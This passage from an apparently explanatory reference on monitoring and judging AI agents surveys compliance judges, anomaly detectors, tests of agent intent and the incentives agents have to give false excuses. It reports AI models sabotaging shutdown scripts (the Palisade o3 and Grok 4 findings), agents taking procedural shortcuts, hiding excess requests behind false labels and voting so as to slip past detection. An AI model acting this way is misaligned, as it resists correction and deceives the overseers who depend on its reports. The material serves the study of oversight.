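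These models are now several generations old, and later tests use records closer to an agent's real work. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) created about 60,000 pairs by matching 733 recorded sessions of web agents with rules such as "do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". About 42% of the pairs contain a violation, so a program that never reported one would be right about 58% of the time. General-purpose models with about 70 billion parameters scored above 88%, but models with three to eight billion scored only 61–69%.

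A language model also produced most of the labels in this test. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. The disagreements mostly involved ambiguous rules or sessions that required specialist knowledge. A score of 88% is therefore close to the highest the test can reliably measure.

Wen and colleagues found that two versions of Llama Guard, a model that screens for harmful material, often labeled sessions "safe" when they clearly broke a rule. For example, buying alcohol is harmless on a shopping site but forbidden in many companies' purchasing systems, and a filter that checks for harm wouldn't flag it. Institutions therefore can't assume that an agent's built-in safety filter will enforce their norms.

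Speed matters because the institution opens a case for every event. The 70-billion-parameter models took 200 to 360 milliseconds per judgment. Wen and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model that was faster and, by their account, more accurate than the larger ones. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes another small model, which checks a record against several criteria at once in a median of 79 milliseconds. The paper also reports how many violations the model passes as compliant, a number that can be high even when overall accuracy is high.

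Ye and Steinhardt used such a judge in their simulated social platform, chatbot market and fishery. A small model, GPT-5 mini, read an agent's last three rounds and rated the latest one as compliant, uncertain or a clear violation. They compared it with a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4, and the two agreed on 81–89% of the agents. In all three environments, the cheaper judge missed violations more often than it reported false ones. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, but the cheaper judge's tendency towards leniency matches what He and colleagues found.

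Even a lenient judge produces many false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose that one event in 100 violates a norm and that a detector has the same error rates as ChatGPT-4 in the household test. Among 10,000 events, it would flag 49 of the 100 violations and 396 of the 9,900 acts that broke no norm, so about nine flags in ten would be wrong. An agent that has done nothing wrong will deny the violation, but the procedure does not recognise denial as an argument. Unless triage catches the error, the case is classed as direct disobedience. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume an infallible institution, and they leave the right to contest its decisions to future work.

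Reviewing each flag a second time should help. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard that must quote the relevant clause and the evidence for each suspected breach, and a simple program checks that the quotations are real. The same model then reviews the finding and rejects it if the clause was optional, did not apply to this agent or situation, or was satisfied. The first tier similarly separates duties from breaches, since an institution can be wrong about either. *AgentPolicyForge* tests the guard on 1,709 recorded calls from 114 multi-agent sessions, but the method was developed on half of those sessions, so the results don't show how well it would work on new ones.

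Other researchers avoid judgment calls. The monitoring scheme in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) can detect and enforce only policies with objective criteria, and the researchers had to pick those policies out of each test's rules by hand.

### Detecting a shift across many agents

A judge that reads one agent's record at a time would miss the 50 courier agents that learn to send their requests in the same second. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a framework that monitors the whole population for such patterns. It keeps a tamper-evident log of events, raises an alarm when a statistic drifts from its usual value, estimates which agents are responsible, and intervenes.

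The alarm uses a cumulative sum. At each step the detector subtracts the normal value and a small allowance for noise from the current value of the statistic, then adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the data service normally has 20 requests waiting, allows 5 for noise and sets the threshold at 60. If the queue jumps to 45, the total grows by 20 a minute and the alarm comes after three minutes. A queue of 25 would never set it off. Alqithami assumes that hostile agents may try to stay just below the threshold. In the full framework the threshold adjusts itself to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.

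To assign responsibility, the framework tests statistically whether earlier events help to predict later ones, and links them where they do. It then traces every chain of links from each agent's actions to the harmful event. A chain with one link counts 0.8, one with two links counts 0.8², and so on. An agent's responsibility is its share of the total. If one courier's action leads to the overload through one link and another's through three, their chains count 0.8 and 0.512, so the first courier gets 61% of the responsibility. However, a link doesn't establish causation, because one event can predict another without causing it.

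Alqithami tested the framework in 87,480 simulation runs of two simple games. The agents learned by trial and error and were not language models. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource, and a request close to the maximum breaks the norm. In the other, they contribute to a common pot, and contributing too little breaks the norm. The main runs had 10, 50 or 100 agents and lasted 2,000 steps. In some of these runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned faulty or hostile at step 200.

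The detector needed a median of 71 steps to notice the violations, and a quarter of the delays exceeded 177 steps. If a step at the data service lasted a minute, the service would typically learn of the problem after more than an hour. The theoretical part of the paper still gives a median delay of 9 steps, which the paper's results contradict.

When 10% of the agents were faulty or hostile, the framework ranked one of them as the top suspect 97% of the time. This is a strong result, but it covers only cases where the framework produced a score. The score also doesn't show intent, because a broken agent and a hostile one can do the same damage and receive the same score. An institution could use the score to fill in the "actor" in its case record, but it would still have to find out why the agent did it.

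Compared with ordinary learning agents, the framework modestly reduced the share of norm-breaking interactions in 96% of the 324 settings, by a median of 11.9%. In the standard version of the resource game with 50 agents, the share fell from 75% to 63%, so most interactions still broke the norm. With 500 agents, the reduction shrank to 1.5%, or 4.1% when some agents were hostile.

Alqithami also ran the framework with parts switched off. With only the detector running, the share of violations stayed at 75%, and penalties alone did not change it either. Nearly all of the improvement came from "patching", in which the framework loads a small safety module into an offending agent to limit what it can do. The data service could not do this to other people's agents.

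A fixed cap on requests eliminated violations and left the agents better off as a group. Regimentation clearly works better than the framework when a program can measure the forbidden act exactly, as it can in these games. Alqithami points out that a cap doesn't identify culprits, but there is less need to identify them when the cap prevents violations.

The framework can also make outcomes less fair. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Alqithami's earlier conference paper, reported that the framework significantly reduced inequality. The longer version reports mixed effects on inequality, and in the resource game with 50 agents, the framework made the allocation slightly less equal.

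### What a monitor can miss

Many violations don't change the result of the work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested whether agents followed regulations while they completed tasks, by checking every tool they used. Some of the most successful agents systematically took procedural shortcuts, especially when several agents shared the work. A monitor that checked only finished tasks would have rated these agents highly. Pressure from a supposed authority triggered violations most reliably.

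Other breaches appear only when a monitor adds up several permitted acts. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a shopping agent may spend at most $200 and buy only one cake. Each item it adds to the basket is allowed on its own, but the basket ends up with two cakes and a total above the limit. A monitor that checks each click separately will approve them all, and one that waits for the complete session may be too late to stop the purchase. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested whether models can predict a violation from the first few steps.

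Sometimes the fact that makes an action a violation isn't in the agent's record. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a staffing plan that only managers and the personnel department may see, but neither the file's name nor the user's message indicates this. The agent shares all three files as asked, and so breaks a rule.

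Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this sort and 60 safe ones. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each carried out the forbidden act in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. A checker that read only the content of messages and files classified 68.8% of the cases correctly, compared with 93.0% for their system, Sentinel. Sentinel keeps a map of the company's people, documents and access rules, applies each proposed action to a copy of the map, and blocks the action if the result would break a rule.

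The researchers gave Sentinel a complete and correct map, which few real monitors have. In most companies, the facts in such a map are scattered across several systems. Still, the comparison suggests that better records can improve detection more than a cleverer judge can. Better records also help with the second tier, because an institution that knows which facts the agent could see can check the agent's claim that it didn't know the file was restricted.

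The hardest violation to detect may be a false statement that follows every procedural rule. Suppose the road-data service lets agents report closures but requires the reports to be true. A courier's agent reports that a bridge is closed when it is open. The agent uses the right form, signs with its own name and stays within the request limit. Nothing in the log looks wrong, so the service can discover the violation only by checking the bridge.

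Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calls such errors "confident-wrong". They are fluent, well-formed answers that follow the protocol but are false. Unlike a crash or a timeout, they produce no signal of their own. They also accumulate when agents rely on each other's work. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time, even though no step shows a fault.

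Asking other agents for a second opinion may not help much. Mittal argues that agents with the same training data and similar prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so a large majority can be confidently wrong together. If several couriers' agents misread the same roadworks notice, they will all confirm that the bridge is closed. He proposes asking agents questions whose answers the institution already knows, and regularly checking each agent's claims against what later turns out to be true. His case is theoretical, with no measurements, but both ideas would suit the data service, which could ask agents about roads that its own cameras cover.

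Mittal is referring to honest errors. An agent that wanted to keep rivals off the bridge could send an identical report, and a camera showing the bridge open would not reveal whether the report was a mistake or a lie.

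## What besides the agent's word shows intent?

To learn whether the courier's false report about the bridge was a mistake or a lie, the data service could check how the courier reports closures on roads that no rival uses. If it makes as many errors there, it is probably unreliable. If its errors occur only where they keep rivals away, it probably lied to keep them off the bridge.

In this reasoning, an intention is a reason for acting, and the evidence for it is how the agent's behaviour would change if that reason disappeared. The reasoning doesn't depend on whether software has a mind.

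### Intention as a counterfactual

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) formalized this idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have performed the act had the act made no difference to that outcome. They work out what the agent would have done from a model of causes and effects, the probabilities the agent assigns, and its utilities (numbers for how much it values each result). They assume the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

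Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition. An agent that chose act *a* intended an outcome *O* if another act *a′* would have been just as good for it, had *a′* been certain to bring about *O* as well:

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

EU stands for expected utility, and *O* may include only what is necessary for the inequality to hold. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't burn the garage if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, although he knows that he will.

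The same test applies to the covert courier's agent. Suppose a loading bay is worth 10 to the agent, the extra 300 requests reduce that value by 1, and it gets the bay only if it sends 400. Sending 400 is then worth 9 and sending 100 is worth 0. If the service guaranteed the bay, sending 100 would be worth 10, so the agent would send 100 instead. This shows that it intends to get the bay. If the service were going to be slow for everyone anyway, sending 100 would still be worth 0 and the agent would still send 400, so the delay is a side effect.

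The breach is a side effect too. The agent would still send 400 requests to get the bay even if the service were going to record a breach however few it sent. Of the six versions, only the protester and the provocateur intend the breach itself, because they need it to make their point. An institution that punished only breaches intended in this strict sense would punish the protester but not the covert courier.

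"Intentional violation" therefore has to have a weaker meaning, that the agent knew its act would break the norm and went ahead. Lawyers similarly distinguish direct intent from indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Gervais and Nay explain that American tort law treats a harm as intentional if the person knew with substantial certainty that it would follow.

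The false retry labels are better evidence that the agent knew about the limit than the number of requests is, because the labels serve to hide the excess from the service. The agent would have no reason to add them if it didn't know about the limit, or if the service couldn't detect the excess anyway.

The definition of an intended *act* is less useful for software. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that the agent could have acted differently and that no alternative had a higher expected utility. A person with epilepsy doesn't intend a seizure, because no other act was possible. The faulty retry loop's resending is unintended for the same reason, since its code resends after every timeout. But they concede that the answer depends on which options the model includes, as with someone who acts with a gun to his head. An operator could argue that any program has only one option, because it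 follows its code. The service would do better to count everything the agent's tools allow it to do as an option.

### Choosing the comparison

The result also depends on which alternative the institution compares the act with. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job at the same pay would have pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. The data service should likewise compare the courier's 400 requests with 100, the most the rule allows. Comparing them with zero would also show that the courier wants traffic information, which is true of every user.

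Testing an agent's reasons one at a time can miss intent when each reason is sufficient on its own. Suppose the courier's agent also gains 10 from slowing its rivals. If the service guarantees it a bay, it still floods the service to slow the rivals, and if the rivals are slow anyway, it still floods the service to get the bay. Separate tests would therefore suggest that it intended neither outcome. Both definitions address this by allowing the tester to fix several outcomes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking all of them is infeasible in practice.

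They also found a flaw in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intending a particular result, which requires that result to be the best one possible under the chosen act. Consider an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Its best result occurs when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. The newer definition excludes outcomes that the agent doesn't believe it can affect. Without this correction, the data service might blame an agent for a rival's breakdown that happened to benefit the agent.

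### Changing the situation

An institution can't inspect the beliefs and utilities of another operator's agent. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent behaves differently when an outcome in its environment is held fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to such interventions and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents satisfy these conditions approximately at best.

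Their clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Other researchers had trained an agent on such levels and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it had never intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, would have looked the same on ordinary levels, but it did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it.

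Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. In another exchange, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

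One exchange shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since the model changed its behaviour when the user would have the knowledge either way, the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more plausible explanation is that the added sentence, which was meant to change only what the user already knew, also drew attention to what the text was about.

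The data service could design a change for each version of the 400 requests.

| What the service changes | Which agent should stop sending extra requests |
| --- | --- |
| It answers every request at once | The one with the faulty retry loop |
| It states the limit in every reply | The one that never saw the new limit |
| It reserves a loading bay for the courier, however many requests arrive | The covert courier |
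| It sends the fastest open route to a hospital in its first reply | The one with the sick passenger |
| It opens a review of the limit | The protester |
| It announces a suspension in advance, whatever the agent does | The provocateur |

The retry loop passes a test of intention because it stops resending once it has an answer. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. For the service, knowing which change makes an agent stop matters more than knowing whether the agent intends anything.

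Some of these tests are impractical. Reserving a bay rewards an agent that cheated, and the covert courier might take the offer as a sign that someone is watching and stop for that reason. An agent built on a language model can also respond differently to the same situation, so a single trial is weak evidence. The tests show how the agent behaves now, and its operator may have changed it since the breach. An operator willing to run a copy of the agent in a simulated service could test it more easily and repeat each trial many times.

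### Changing the instructions

The second row of the table differs from the others because stating the limit changes what the agent knows without changing its rewards. Researchers used a similar method in a dispute over whether AI models resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and told it to allow its machine to shut down if a warning came. In some runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

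Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model, o3, had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown came first, the sabotage disappeared. This suggests that o3 had misjudged which instruction took priority, because an agent determined to keep running would have had the same reason to resist under the clearer instruction.

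Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. Ambiguous instructions can't explain those cases. But the cases don't establish self-preservation, since a model that has learned to put finishing its task above almost everything else would behave the same way. To separate these two motives, a tester would also have to change the task, for example by letting the model finish before the shutdown.

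For the data service, the equivalent is to state the limit and its priority in the reply that the agent reads: "The limit is 100 a minute, and it applies even if your task is unfinished." An agent that complies from then on was probably uninformed or confused, but one that continues under a new access key was neither. The message takes little effort to add and, unlike most of the other tests, gives an honest agent the information it needs to obey.

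### Inferring purpose as courts do

Gervais and Nay base their legal proposal on how courts already handle intent. Courts cannot observe mental states, so they infer intent from conduct and sometimes attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Under the proposal, the same AI conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial, and responsibility would remain with the developers, deployers and users.

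Gervais and Nay propose five factors: whether the system chose its own means, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was.

In an experiment on persistence, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system in an environment with missing software, denied permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach, in some cases a different programming language. Courts often treat such adjustment as a sign of purpose.

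Adaptation distinguishes the faulty loop from the covert courier quite well. The loop resends the same request after each timeout, whereas a courier's agent may change its labels or its access key after a refusal. But the agent with the sick passenger would also try one route after another. Adaptation shows that an agent is pursuing a goal, but not whether the goal is bad or whether the agent knows the rule.

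The last three factors have little to do with the agent's purpose. They are reasons to hold someone accountable for the harm, as Gervais and Nay intend. A marketplace that used the whole list to classify violations would make a serious mistake with opacity, because a broken agent whose behaviour nobody can explain would score as more "intentional" than a cheating agent with clear logs.

The law also has the categories that the typology of disobedience lacks. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, ranks states of mind from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. The agent that starts 50 searches without counting them fits recklessness, and the one that skips notices to save time fits negligence. For negligence, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging blame by the probabilities the agent should have assigned. Their example is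 a doctor who thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning. The service could likewise judge an agent by what it would have known if it had read the notices.

### Random errors and biased errors

Interventions take time, so an institution may want a cue from an agent's ordinary record. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes one for shared knowledge bases in which agents vote on whether to accept each other's contributions. High-entropy errors, which follow no predictable pattern, suggest a malfunction, while a systematic bias that correlates with the quality of the contributions suggests hostility. Agents that appear to be malfunctioning go into quarantine, and sanctions against them don't escalate.

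Johnson gives no formula, but a small example shows how such a cue could work. Suppose several agents each vote on 50 good and 50 bad contributions. The correlation between votes and quality is +1 for an agent that approves everything good and rejects everything bad, and −1 for one that does the reverse. Entropy measures how unpredictable a vote is once the quality is known, from 0 bits for an agent that always votes the same way on contributions of the same quality to 1 bit for one that votes by coin toss.

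| Agent | Good approved | Bad approved | Correlation | Entropy | What the cue suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful reviewer | 45 | 5 | +0.80 | 0.47 | Nothing wrong |
| Agent that votes at random because of a fault | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1.00 | Malfunction |
| Saboteur | 10 | 40 | −0.60 | 0.72 | Hostility |
| Careful reviewer with "approve" and "reject" swapped by a bug | 5 | 45 | −0.80 | 0.47 | Hostility |
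| Saboteur that votes at random on 92 items and against quality on 8 | 23 | 27 | −0.08 | 1.00 | Malfunction |

The cue correctly classifies the first three agents but not the last two. The swapped votes look more hostile than real sabotage because the bug turns every correct judgment into an error. The patient saboteur looks broken, and 100 votes are too few to tell it from a voter that really is random, which would show a correlation at least as far from zero nearly half the time. If the saboteur's eight chosen votes concern its rivals' best work and its own worst, it loses little beyond some reputation by voting randomly on everything else.

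Software tends to repeat the same mistake under the same conditions. The faulty retry loop's requests, for example, have low entropy but show no bias towards anything its operator would gain from, so the cue is inconclusive.

Other evidence can help show whether the agent swapped its votes on purpose. Johnson requires each vote to carry a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". A reviewer with the bug would reject contributions it had just labelled well-sourced, whereas a competent saboteur would choose a label that matched its vote. The knowledge base could also show the agent a few contributions of known quality in which no rival has a stake. The bug would reverse those votes too, but a saboteur would have no reason to reverse them.

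The cue also depends on someone knowing which contributions are good. Johnson's simulation gives each contribution a quality score, but he acknowledges that real knowledge bases have no such scores. In practice, the institution would probably have to compare each vote with the majority's. A reviewer who correctly rejected a popular falsehood would then show the same bias as a saboteur.

There is no direct evidence that the cue works. Johnson simulated 100 agents, 10% of them broken, but never compared the results with and without the separate treatment of broken agents. He reports that the system wrongly sanctioned 3.3% of honest and broken agents in one scenario and 6.8% in another, but also that no agent was ever sanctioned. These statements contradict each other, so the rates don't support the cue. Johnson also accepts that an agent could bias results without breaking any rule, by voting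 only when it expects to sway the outcome.

### Motives in 163,754 deviations

How suspicious an institution should be initially depends partly on how often deviations are hostile. The largest count comes from *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, by Wu, Li and Liu (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A skill is an add-on package of code and written instructions that gives an agent new abilities, such as reading files or using passwords. For 49,943 skills from the public registry for OpenClaw, the researchers compared what each package declared with what it could do, and treated every mismatch as a deviation.

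They found 250,706 deviations and assigned a probable cause to 163,754 of them, using fixed rules for somewhat under half and a language model for the rest. They attributed 81.1% to oversight, such as poor documentation or leftover template code, and 18.9% to adversarial intent, such as stealing passwords.

The 81.1% non-adversarial share includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier could not place on either side. Excluding them lowers the share to 80.1%, and counting them all as adversarial lowers it to about 76%, so the ambiguous cases don't overturn the finding.

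The researchers' definition of a deviation matters more, because about 40% of the deviations they categorized were abilities that a package declared but never used, which are mostly harmless. Hidden abilities are more worrying. If nearly all the adversarial labels belong to them, roughly 31% of hidden abilities are hostile. The classifier rated 8.8% of all skills as malicious, but that figure counts packages rather than deviations.

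The intent labels are also less certain than the precise percentages suggest. Two people checked 150 deviations, but only to see whether the evidence showed the claimed ability, and nobody validated the judgments of intent. Some of those judgments follow from the rules. Any hidden instruction meant to control the agent counts as hijacking, so it isn't surprising that 96% of such cases were labeled adversarial. Another rule treats password access combined with outgoing network traffic as theft. The analysis doesn't record where the traffic goes, so a package that logs in to its own service can look like one that sends the password to a thief.

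Wu and colleagues judged packages before anyone ran them, not what agents did. A package's hidden password reader may never run, and an agent can still cheat when all its add-ons are legitimate. The data service therefore can't assume that four in five of the violations it sees are innocent. But if oversights are anywhere near as common among agents' breaches as among their add-ons, treating unexplained breaches as direct disobedience by default will misjudge many careless operators.

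## Can an agent's account of its own intentions be trusted?

An operator can escape that default if its agent offers an acceptable excuse, whether the operator was careless or cheating. Behavioural tests take time and often need the operator's cooperation. Without them, an institution may have little evidence beyond the agent's own account, and an agent trying to get a mild response has a reason to give whatever account will produce one.

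### Where classification rests on the agent's word

In Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure, the agent supplies most of the information used to classify a violation. The institution considers an excuse or a justification depending on what the agent argues, and a breach can count as civil disobedience only if the agent says it wants reform and will accept the sanction. Logs and witnesses can prove that a breach happened, but they don't establish that the agent wanted reform or a sanction.

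The minimal test for these arguments covers only relevance and contradictions, so a plausible lie about something the institution can't observe will pass. An agent may find it especially easy to match the recorded account, because that account can contain its own words, and it then only has to stay consistent with them. A service can make this condition harder to meet by asking for the agent's version before revealing what the server log contains.

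The test is therefore only as good as the evidence the institution holds.

| Claim to the road-data service | Kind it leads to | Evidence that could contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My requests timed out" | Unintentional violation | The service's own log |
| "I never saw the new limit" | Unintentional violation | A record that the agent loaded the notice or received the limit in a reply |
| "My passenger has chest pains" | Norm exception | The taxi's route, which the taxi company holds, and hospital records, which the service can't see |
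| "I am protesting against the limit and accept a suspension" | Civil disobedience | Earlier attempts to hide the same breach |

The claim about the sick passenger is the hardest to check and also benefits the agent most, since an accepted justification can cancel the sanction. An agent can invent the protest claim after the fact, because Slavkovik and colleagues set no deadline for declaring a breach. A courier's agent could disguise its requests for weeks and say it was protesting only when the service confronts it.

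An agent whose claim fails the test is no worse off than if it had stayed silent, because either way the violation is classed as direct disobedience. An institution could add a penalty for false claims to its enforcement policy, but Slavkovik and colleagues don't mention one.

### When a false excuse pays

The calculation that follows is this reference's own. Let *s* be the full sanction for direct disobedience, *m* the milder response to an accepted excuse, *f* an extra penalty for a false claim, and *p* the probability that the service exposes a lie. A cheat that stays silent pays *s*. A cheat that lies pays *m* if the lie passes and *s* + *f* if it doesn't, so on average it pays

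(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*(*s* + *f*).

This is less than *s*, and lying pays, when

*p* < (*s* − *m*) / (*s* − *m* + *f*).

With *s* = 10, *m* = 2 and *f* = 8, the threshold is 8/16, or 0.5, so the service has to expose at least half of all false excuses to remove the incentive to lie. With no extra penalty, the threshold is 8/8, or 1, so an agent gains by lying unless exposure is certain. An agent can gain even more from a false justification, because an accepted one can reduce *m* to zero, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.56.

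When lying carries little risk, it also weakens the norm itself. Suppose the covert courier gains 5 from each breach and would obey if it expected a penalty of 10. If the service exposes one false excuse in five and adds no penalty for lying, the expected penalty is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so breaking the limit becomes profitable.

Raising *f* enough to deter lying can also discourage honest agents from speaking up. At an exposure rate of 10%, the penalty would have to reach 72, more than seven times the sanction for the breach. Let *q* be the probability that the service treats a true excuse as a lie. An honest agent that speaks up then faces (1 − *q*)*m* + *q*(*s* + *f*) on average, which is the liar's formula with *q* in place of *p*. It does better to stay silent if *q* exceeds the same threshold, which is 0.1 when the penalty is 72. An operator whose true excuses are rejected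 more than one time in ten would therefore do better to accept the full sanction and say nothing, and the faulty retry loop would go unreported.

A penalty can discourage liars without silencing honest agents only if the service exposes lies more often than it rejects true excuses. If it exposes 40% of lies and rejects 10% of true excuses, any penalty between 12 and 72 works. Better evidence widens this range, so a log of the service's own timeouts may help more than a harsher penalty.

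The service could instead charge less for breaches that agents confess to. If an agent that admits a deliberate breach pays 7 instead of 10, and *f* stays at 8, the share of lies the service must catch to deter lying falls from 0.5 to 5/16, or about 0.31. But if the service rejects more than 31% of true excuses, an operator whose agent caused a breach through a real fault saves money on average by having it confess to cheating, much as an innocent defendant may accept a plea bargain.

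These figures apply only if someone weighs the expected sanction and can estimate the rates. An operator deciding how its agent should answer complaints might do this roughly, but an agent that improvises an answer may not calculate at all. An operator may also lie about a fault for reasons unrelated to the sanction, such as protecting its reputation with customers.

### Claims that cost something

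An institution doesn't have to verify a claim if an agent would lose more than it gained by making the claim falsely. Requiring protesters to accept a sanction can create this condition. By default, Slavkovik and colleagues sanction protesters and record their protest, so a cheat doesn't reduce its penalty by posing as a protester. In the formula, *m* equals *s* and the threshold falls to zero. This protection would disappear if the service shortened protesters' suspensions, because the covert courier would then have a reason to protest too.

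The promise to accept a sanction has little value until the institution imposes the sanction. A suspension also has little effect if the operator can register a new agent the same afternoon. And a courier that profits from a higher limit may gladly accept a single suspension to get its complaint into the record of protests.

Apologies raise the same question of cost. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studies it in a simulated population of 100 players who meet in pairs for an average of ten rounds. In each round, a player can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*, or defect, which changes neither payoff. Before the first round, players can agree to cooperate throughout. Proposing the agreement slightly lowers the proposer's payoff, and a player that breaks it owes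 its partner compensation *δ*. Players sometimes make the opposite of the move they intended, and in the noisier runs this happens one time in ten.

A player that defects can preserve the agreement by apologising, which means paying its partner an amount *γ*. Players are more likely to copy those that earn more, so successful strategies spread.

The outcome depends on whether a player gives up more by apologising (*γ*) than by cooperating (*c*). The paper sets *c* at 1 and the partner's benefit from cooperation, *b*, at 2, so two honest partners each earn 1 a round. If an apology transfers only 0.5 to the victim, a player that defects and apologises every round earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while its victim loses 0.5. If an apology transfers 2, the defector earns nothing and the victim gets 1. In the simulations, players that always defected and apologised took over when *γ* was below *c*, and the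 population cooperated less than when players retaliated for every broken agreement. When *γ* was between *c* and *δ* (4 in these runs), players that cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others did best.

Apologies can also cost too much. In one version of the game with frequent mistakes, retaliation became the better strategy again once an apology cost about 7. According to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, the upper limit is reached when paying for a mistake prevents a player from cooperating in future. When players set their own prices, those that demanded a larger apology than they would offer always did badly.

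For the data service, the equivalent of *γ* is *m*, the penalty it imposes even when it accepts an excuse. If a breach is worth 5 to the courier and the penalty is 2, a courier whose lies always pass gains 3 each time. If the penalty is 6, it loses 1 each time, even though the service never exposes a lie. An operator with a fault that occurs once a year incurs the penalty of 6 only once a year. The service does not need to know who is sincere, because a high enough penalty makes frequent "accidents" unprofitable.

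The analogy is limited because every player in the model saves the same amount by defecting, whereas the service doesn't know what a breach is worth to each operator. A fee of 6 might ruin a small courier and mean nothing to the rich owner of the speeding car. If a loading bay is worth 9, an accepted excuse would have to cost nearly the full sanction, leaving hardly any leniency for honest agents.

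The players in the model also follow fixed strategies that spread by imitation, whereas language models have learned to apologise from human text, where an apology is often just politeness. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's apology predicts what it does next. They gave two copies of the same language model a result they had chosen for an earlier round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason such as remorse, trust repair or politeness. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate or defect.

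The 8,640 games covered four models, and their apologies often didn't match their actions. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. A service would be wrong to take either apology as a sign of guilt or of better conduct to come.

In 480 of the games, an apologising model could also offer compensation by taking on part of its partner's penalty. After one side had defected, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not. This is weak evidence that apologies work better when the apologiser gives something up. Only 60 of these games per model began with one side defecting, and the compensation involved no real sacrifice, because the models saw adjusted penalties but the game ended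 after the next move and the adjustment never counted. The finding that words alone predict little is based on far more games.

When a model gives "trust repair" as its reason and then defects, Ufeoshi and colleagues describe a mismatch between language and behaviour rather than calling the model deceptive. The mismatch could also arise without deception, if the model produces its reason and its move through separate processes that don't inform each other.

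### Honest mistakes about one's own reasons

A false account is a lie only if the agent has reason to know that it is false. Singh and Singh allow for this by testing facts and beliefs separately. If a self-driving car says it crossed a solid line to avoid a collision, but a faulty sensor had reported an obstacle that wasn't there, the explanation is false but sincere. In the court cases they studied, judges concentrated on people's intentions and the circumstances, and the facts were seldom the main issue. The minimal test, by contrast, covers whether the account conflicts with the facts but not whether the agent believed it.

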